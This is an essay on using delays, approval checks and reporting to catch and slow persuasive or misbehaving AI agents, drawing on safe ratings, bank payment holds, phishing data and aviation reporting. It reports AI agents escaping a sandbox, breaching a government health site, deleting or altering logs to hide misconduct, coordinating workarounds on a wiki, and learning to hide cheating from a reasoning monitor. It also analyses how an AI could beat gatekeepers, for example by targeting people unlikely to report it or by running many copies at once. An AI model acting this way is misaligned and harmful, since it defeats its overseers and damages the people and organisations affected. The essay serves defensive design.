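Burglary-resistant safes are rated by how long they can delay a burglar. The standard from the testing company UL (2009) has classes from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6, where the first number is a time in minutes. According to Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, a TL-15 safe passes if UL's engineers can't open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole within 15 minutes. Only time with a tool on the safe counts. The engineers also have the blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works, so an ordinary burglar will probably need longer.

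No gatekeeper has a rating for how long they will resist persuasion. Tarwedge and Datawitch each held out for a few hours in the box game, but each was one person in one game. An organisation can't promise that its reviewers will resist a persuasive system for half an hour. A reliable delay has to come from something other than their resolve, such as a fixed wait before an approval takes effect.

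### Delay after the alarm

Suppose a break-in takes 60 minutes and the guards need 40 minutes to arrive. If an alarm sounds at minute 10, the burglar still has 50 minutes of work left and the guards arrive with 10 to spare. If it sounds at minute 30, only 30 minutes of work remain and they arrive 10 minutes too late. The guards are in time if:

length of the break-in − time before the alarm > response time

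In this example, the alarm has to sound before minute 20.

Delaying a burglar helps the guards only after the alarm has sounded. Suppose a break-in takes 60 minutes and the alarm sounds at minute 30, which gives the guards 30 minutes to respond. The owner then adds a fence that takes 20 minutes to cut. If the fence is outside the sensors, the alarm sounds at minute 50 and the guards still have 30 minutes. If it is inside them, the alarm sounds at minute 30 and the guards have 50 minutes. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military design handbook, therefore counts delay from the first detection and advises that it should equal the guards' response time.

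The position of a sensor can matter as much as the strength of the walls. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of US defence building criteria, gives an example in which an intruder takes 8 minutes and 39 seconds to climb a fence, cross open ground, get through two barriers and complete their task. Guards have nearly all of that time to respond if the sensor is on the fence, but only three minutes if it is a motion sensor in the last room.

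Someone must also believe the alarm, and the IAEA treats detection as complete only when staff have assessed its cause. If they take 15 minutes to decide that the alarm at minute 10 is genuine, the guards set off at minute 25 and arrive five minutes after the burglar has finished. OpenAI's staff had weeks between the first alert and the Hugging Face break-in, but they let the test continue.

### Holding a payment

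British banks apply the same reasoning to customers who have already been persuaded. In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster talks or tricks a customer into sending money. The bank's identity checks don't help because the customer really is making the payment.

A UK bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, but since October 2024 it has been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours more. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the bank must have reasonable grounds by the end of that business day to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. It must also need the extra time to contact the customer or a third party who could help. Unless the law forbids it, the bank must tell the customer why it is holding the payment and what information would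 help it decide. In the United States, a House bill would allow extended holds on suspicious cheques and wire transfers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026).

The hold works even if the customer is as easy to persuade as before, because it gives the bank time to "break the spell", as the Treasury puts it, and to refuse the payment if necessary. The bank's suspicion is the alarm, the hold is the delay, and a phone call or a refusal is the response. But the UK's main payment system moves money almost instantly, so the hold only helps if the bank becomes suspicious before the payment leaves.

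Banks also have a financial reason to act on their suspicions. Under a separate rule that began the same month, they must reimburse most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost, so a bank that ignores a warning sign may have to pay. An AI company that holds risky approvals would similarly need to make a named person responsible for examining them.

### Evidence that waiting helps

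Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much fraud the hold prevents. The Treasury's best forecast was a net benefit of £115.5 million over ten years, or roughly 3% a year of the £460 million that victims lost in 2023. In *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the government's Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews such forecasts, rated the plan for monitoring the rule as weak and said the Treasury should have discussed alternatives to a three-day limit.

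In June 2026, a member of Parliament asked how often banks had used the hold in 2025 and how much fraud it had stopped. Treasury minister Rachel Blake replied that her department doesn't collect data on this (*Payments*, Blake 2026).

National fraud figures don't show what would have happened without the hold. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. But it was evaluating the reimbursement rule and the publication of banks' fraud records, and it attributes at least part of the fall to reimbursement. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that these scams accounted for £316 million of that total in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, with the hold in force. The 2026 figures come from UK Finance, the banks'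 trade body, which counts scams when a bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts them when they happen.

It is also unclear how much a cooling-off period does by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of an AI's effect on people's opinions had faded after five to ten months, but a bank can hold a payment for only days. The theoretical case for waiting is stronger. PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, research for the UK payments regulator, describes how fraudsters push victims to pay before they have thought it over. It recommends slowing the transaction and prompting the customer to reconsider the offer. This is plausible, but the paper gives advice on designing a hold and does not test one.

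When a bank holds a payment, it already suspects fraud, so the outcome doesn't depend on the customer having second thoughts. This is an advantage over a cooling-off period that lets a shopper cancel a purchase within two weeks, because a shopper who still believes the salesperson won't cancel.

### Friction that slows the persuader

Some kinds of friction mostly slow whoever wants the approval, while others mostly use up the gatekeeper's attention.

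| Friction | What it costs an AI system that wants approval | What it costs the people checking |
|---|---|---|
| A wait before approval takes effect | Urgency no longer helps, and others have time to check its claims | Little attention, but good requests wait too |
| A short written request | It can make fewer claims and can't answer each doubt as it arises | The request may leave out something they need |
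| A reader who wasn't in the conversation | It has to persuade someone it may know little about | Another person's time, and some loss of background knowledge |
| More approval prompts | Almost nothing | Attention, every time |

A written request also has the advantage of staying the same while people check it. In conversation, a system can drop a claim as soon as someone doubts it and try another. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write short messages at a human pace.

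A fresh reader has no reason to share the trust an agent has built up with the first gatekeeper, but this benefit disappears if that gatekeeper introduces the request by saying the agent is always right.

Extra prompts burden the user more than the agent, which can produce 50 requests almost as easily as one, while the user must read all 50. Approval fatigue may then make the user more likely to approve the last request than the first. Banks have a similar problem with fraud warnings. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* warns that frequent alerts can make people less responsive to a genuine one, and recommends testing such measures in randomised trials.

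A delay helps less if the persuader can keep talking during it. The New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Fraud check delays well worth the inconvenience, says Banking Ombudsman* (2026) advises people who suspect a scam to stop all contact with the scammer and tell their bank. An organisation could similarly stop an agent from messaging the approver during a hold, except to answer written questions that other reviewers can see.

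Slowing one route may also send a persuader to another. The IAEA calls for "balanced protection", meaning that an intruder should meet comparably effective measures whichever route they take. Britain's payment hold doesn't cover card payments or international transfers. Frontier found that international scams had increased as domestic ones fell, although the increase was smaller than the fall, and most of the people it consulted thought fraudsters were adapting to the new rules. If a company makes everyone wait a week before publishing a model's weights but lets an engineer copy them to a contractor at once, a persuasive system will ask the engineer to do that instead.

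### Systems that work too fast

One objection is that AI works too quickly for delay to matter, and it is a serious one for barriers that only take effort to overcome. If an AI agent could do the 60-minute break-in in six minutes, the guards would arrive 34 minutes too late even if the alarm sounded in the first second. Stopping an agent that fast requires an automatic response, such as cutting its network connection as soon as the alarm sounds.

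A fixed wait, such as a 72-hour hold, lasts just as long however quickly a system can think, though a fast system could use the time to prepare better arguments or approach more people. Real attacks can also take longer than the system's speed suggests. OpenAI's agents needed more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face, which would have been enough time for a person to respond to an alert.

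### Systems that wait

The opposite objection is that an AI system might wait out the delay, as human fraudsters already do. A three-day hold on one payment is a small obstacle to a fraudster willing to spend a year on a victim. The Independent describes a case from a review by Britain's financial regulator in which someone made 403 payments to a romance fraudster over a year and lost more than £72,000. UK Finance says victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed.

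The customer may also defend the payment. In another case from the review, a victim told bank staff about planning to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because a "partner" in the military could accept nothing else. A hold gives staff time to hear such a story, but they still have to recognise it as a sign of fraud and be willing to refuse the payment.

A patient persuader can wait out a waiting period, so an approval should take effect at the end of one only if someone who has independently checked the evidence confirms it, and should otherwise be cancelled. If the open-source project that the Mythos 5 agent targeted had made new contributors wait a week, the wait would have outlasted the agent's 34-hour attempt. But unless someone had examined the code during that week, the maintainer could still have accepted it afterward.

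### The cost to legitimate work

Waiting can be expensive for people who have done nothing wrong. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme describes a customer whose bank held up a $500,000 transfer to buy gold because it suspected a scam. He said the exchange rate then changed and made the gold more expensive. The scheme decided that the bank had been entitled to check, and the customer accepted $1,500 for its poor explanation of the delay. Under Britain's rule, the bank must pay any interest or charges that a hold causes, but not the cost of a missed opportunity.

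Banks limit the total delay by holding few payments. The RPC reports an estimate that only 0.04% to 0.24% of payments raise a possible fraud alert, and a bank doesn't have to hold all of those. Frontier found that stronger fraud controls of all kinds had added some friction, mostly to higher-risk payments, but found little evidence of wider harm to customers or businesses.

An invented example shows why it matters which requests an organisation holds. Suppose one in 20 of the requests it holds is harmful, its staff catch half of the harmful ones during the wait, and delaying a good request costs £100. For every 20 held requests, the delay costs 19 × £100 = £1,900. The hold is worthwhile if a harmful request would do more than this much damage:

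£1,900 / 0.5 = £3,800

If the organisation instead held every request, and only one in 1,000 was harmful, the figure would rise to:

999 × £100 / 0.5 = £199,800

If nobody examined the held requests, no amount of potential damage would justify the wait.

On this reasoning, an agent should rarely have to wait before editing a file that the user can restore, but a company can reasonably wait a week before publishing a model's weights. Some urgent requests are harder to judge. If an agent has found a security flaw in a product and written a fix, waiting a week leaves customers exposed, but installing a false fix could do serious damage within minutes. Having a fresh reviewer test the fix the same day would be better than a long wait.

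## Beatable checks as a source of detection

A check can also reveal what a system is trying to do. An agent that already has a database password can copy the database without anyone knowing. If it has to ask someone for the password, that person learns that it wants access and may tell others. In the Mythos 5 case, a bystander who had run one of the agent's scripts publicly warned everyone about it.

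The agent chooses what to say, so it may hide its real purpose and claim it needs the password to fix a small fault. Even then, someone can later compare the request with what the agent did. The guard in the box game can refuse but has nobody to tell, so the AI player can keep trying until time runs out.

### The race between success and discovery

Suppose a system keeps asking for something that people ought to refuse. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability d, someone refuses and reports the attempt, and the organisation stops the system. Otherwise the person just refuses, and the system can try again. If S is the chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it, then:

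S = p + (1 − p − d) × S

The first term is immediate success. The second is a quiet refusal, which puts the system back where it started. Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + d)

With p at 5% and d at 20%, the system has a 0.05 / 0.25 = 20% chance of success. Quiet refusals make the process longer but don't change this figure. If nobody ever reports an attempt, d is zero and the system is certain to succeed eventually. At 5% per attempt, its chance of having succeeded at least once passes 50% on the 14th attempt and 95% on the 59th.

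| Chance that someone reports an attempt | Overall chance of success if each attempt has a 5% chance | Overall chance of success if each attempt has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 83% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% | 2% |

A gatekeeper who gives in to 5% of attempts but reports half of them is therefore much safer than one who gives in to 1% and reports 1%. An organisation that measures only how often its staff refuse would prefer the second.

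Reporting can't prevent a success on the first attempt, so the overall chance of success never falls below p. If one wrong approval would be catastrophic, 5% is far too high however many people report.

### When the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chances, that attempts happen one at a time, and that a report stops the system immediately. But a persuader may learn from each refusal. If its chance of success starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with every attempt, while d stays at 20%, its overall chance is about 39% instead of 20%. Gatekeepers can learn too, and a user who has refused one strange request may be quicker to report the next.

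A system may also choose people who are unlikely to report it, such as a new contractor or someone working alone at home. If these people report only 2% of attempts, a system that keeps trying, with a 5% chance of success per attempt, will succeed before anyone reports it 71% of the time.

Many copies of a system can try at once. If 20 copies each make one attempt before anyone can act on a report, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

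1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

At least one person will report an attempt about 99% of the time, so the organisation will almost certainly find out. But the report will often come too late to prevent the harm, and can then only help limit it.

The risk of discovery could also deter a system from trying. With p at 5% and d at 20%, discovery is four times as likely as success, so an attempt is worthwhile only if the system would gain more than four times as much from success as it would lose from discovery. This would deter only systems that weigh such risks, and the Mythos 5 agent kept going after someone had exposed it.

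### How often people report phishing

The best data on reporting comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks and who reports them. Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report found that 20% of people reported the test email, and 11% of those who clicked also reported it.

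Far fewer people click. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives Verizon's latest median click rates as 1.4% for test emails and 2% for tests by phone. Putting the email figure into the formula with the 20% reporting rate gives:

1.4 / (1.4 + 20) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5%

This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different years and probably from different companies. There is no matching figure for how often employees report phone tests. They may well report them less often, since they can report an email with one click but have to describe a phone call from memory.

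Reports also tend to arrive after the damage has started. In Verizon's 2018 report, the first click on a phishing email came after about 16 minutes and the first report of it after about 28. If a company sends a test email to 100 people who each have a 1.4% chance of clicking, there is a 76% chance that at least one clicks. About 20 will report it, which won't help whoever clicked first but lets the security team delete the email from everyone else's inbox.

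People may report agents less often than phishing emails, because a phishing email comes from a stranger, while an agent is usually a tool that its user chose and likes. Yan and Anthropic measured how often people refused an agent's harmful requests, but nobody seems to have measured how often people report such requests.

### What makes a report more likely

A log can reveal an attempt that nobody reported at the time, but only if the log is complete and the agent can't edit it. During the events around the Hugging Face break-in, some OpenAI models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). An organisation should therefore send a copy of each log entry to a computer that the agent can't access.

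Outside researchers found another group of OpenAI's agents through a log on a third-party website. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The wiki's moderators had deleted pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. Fortune (2026) adds that when the deletions began in June, one agent left a workaround on a backup page for the others.

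The agents had never addressed these researchers, so they could not win their trust or explain the posts away. A company can get the same benefit by giving its logs to a reviewer who has no contact with the agent, but that reviewer may be slow. The moderators were deleting pages in June, and the researchers published their findings in September. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode, though Fortune reports that the agents stopped abruptly after the wiki received visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI.

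People also report more readily when it is easy and they don't expect punishment. American aviation has had a system of this kind since 1976. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it in confidence to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't impose a penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents.

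Protection from punishment matters most for people who approve a request and then realise their mistake. They may be the only ones who know that the system's request should have been refused, and they have the most to lose by speaking up. The phishing figure of 11% suggests that most of them say nothing, although some who clicked may never have realised that the link was phishing.

### Planted requests

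Organisations can plant imitations of harmful requests to measure how often staff report them, as well as how often they refuse them. Suppose staff report 10 of 50 planted requests. The best estimate of d is 20%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 34%. If p is 5%, the system's overall chance of success is then between 13% and 33%. The test should continue after the report, to measure how long the organisation takes to stop the agent.

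Whether planted requests make people better at their jobs is less clear. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who reported suspicious emails helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. But the usual practice of showing training material to anyone who clicks on a test email did not make people more resistant, and may have made them more likely to click in future. DomainTools, a security company, says that Verizon's 2025 report found more encouraging results from training people to report phishing. But employees who are tested often may dismiss a real attack as another test.

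More reporting brings more false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and people report 20% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, they will report 20 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, or about 50 false alarms for each real one. A security team that can't handle that many will start ignoring reports, so it needs a quick way to sort them.

### The Medicare breach

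A report achieves nothing until someone acts on it. If the system in the first example can make ten more attempts after someone reports it, its chance of success becomes:

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.52, or 52%

The delay therefore raises the system's chance from 20% to more than half.

OpenAI and the Australian government took months to deal with a breach in June 2026. OpenAI had asked an experimental agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, a task it should have done with published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server and opened internal files. OpenAI says the agent did not reach individual patients' records.

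OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed old training and testing runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.

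| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone at the agency noticing it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the agency confirming the flaw | Five days |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office learning of it | Nine days |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The facts were still unreliable after the wait. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials, such as passwords, but IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after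 Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces a later statement in which OpenAI says the agent did retrieve credentials.

During those weeks, the agency didn't know about a flaw that anyone else could have found and used. Its own systems had not caught the agent, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why the agency's systems missed the agent.

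The agent never asked anyone for access, so no gatekeeper gave in. If it had needed an official's permission, the agency would have known in June that an AI system had requested its non-public files, whatever the official decided. Instead, the discovery depended on OpenAI keeping records and choosing to search them. Its wider search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

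OpenAI apologises for both the breach and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company now promises to notify affected organisations immediately. The Australian government is considering making such reports compulsory, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would welcome. A legal deadline would be more dependable than a promise, since a company may be tempted to delay embarrassing news by continuing to investigate. The recipient also needs to see an urgent warning quickly, which is unlikely if staff check the inbox only once a day.

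### False reassurance

A weak check can make people feel safer than they are. Suppose a system has made ten harmful requests and none has succeeded. If people report 20% of such requests, the chance that nobody has reported any is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%, so a lack of reports is fairly good evidence that there were fewer attempts. If people report only 2%, the chance is 82%, and a lack of reports is almost no evidence of that. A manager who doesn't know the reporting rate can't tell these situations apart.

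OpenAI's researchers had this problem before the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's monitoring did not alert the people running the test to what the agents were doing. If the researchers took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong, they were mistaken.

False reassurance does the most damage when it leads people to drop another safeguard. Green made a similar argument about governments that adopt faulty algorithms because a person will check the results. A company might likewise let an agent work on its live database instead of a copy because a developer approves each command.

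### The moral crumple zone

A weak check can also protect the wrong party. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system the operator barely controlled. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

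In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

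Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, so there was some basis for blaming her. But Uber had given one person a dull job that many people would eventually do badly, and it was better placed than she was to change that.

Approval prompts could easily have the same effect. If an agent deletes a database, the log will show that a developer clicked "allow", perhaps on the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. The company that designed the prompts can then say a human made the decision. This is unfair, and it weakens the check, because developers who expect to be blamed have a good reason not to report what happened. Investigators should therefore ask how many requests the developer had to handle and what each prompt showed.

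### Selection for behaviour that escapes notice

A check that catches real misbehaviour can still leave behind the kind it can't detect. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model, of which ten misbehave in ways that reviewers notice and five misbehave in ways they don't. After the developer discards the first ten, only five of the remaining 90 misbehave. That is an improvement, but the reviewers will never report those five, so d is now zero for all the misbehaviour that is left.

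Training against a check can be worse than using it to choose between models, because training may teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read an AI system's written reasoning on programming tasks, and penalised the system during training when the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the system still cheated often but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

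The same could happen with human reviewers. If a company trains its agent to avoid whatever its users report, the agent may learn to make requests that don't look suspicious. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to measure the trained model. But a developer who keeps changing the model until it passes those checks is still selecting for models that can pass them.

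### When to remove a check

These objections justify removing a check if it keeps people from adopting a better one. Suppose a prompt stops 14% of dangerous commands, about the share that Anthropic's testers refused, and a sandbox would stop 90%. If the two fail independently, using both stops about 91%, so the prompt is worth keeping if it costs little. But if managers won't pay for a sandbox because they think the prompt is enough, removing the prompt could persuade them to buy one, which would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 14% to 90%.

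Removing a check also makes sense when it takes up attention that people need elsewhere. A developer who no longer has to approve every edit to a text file may look more carefully at a request to delete a database. A reviewer can still find out what the agent did if the company keeps a log of the edits, but without one, removing the approval prompt also removes the chance of detection.

A check that exists mainly so that someone can take the blame is also a good candidate for removal. If the approver has neither the time nor the information to refuse, the company should provide both or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard. If the company removes the check, it needs to tell anyone who relied on it, such as customers or regulators.

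Removing a check just because it sometimes fails is usually a mistake, especially when nothing will replace it. Even a person who approves most harmful requests may report a few, and one report can expose an agent that is making the same request elsewhere. Before replacing a check, a company can run the new one alongside it for a while and count what only the old one catches. Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that its automated classifier missed, which is a fairly strong case for dropping routine prompts once the classifier is in place.
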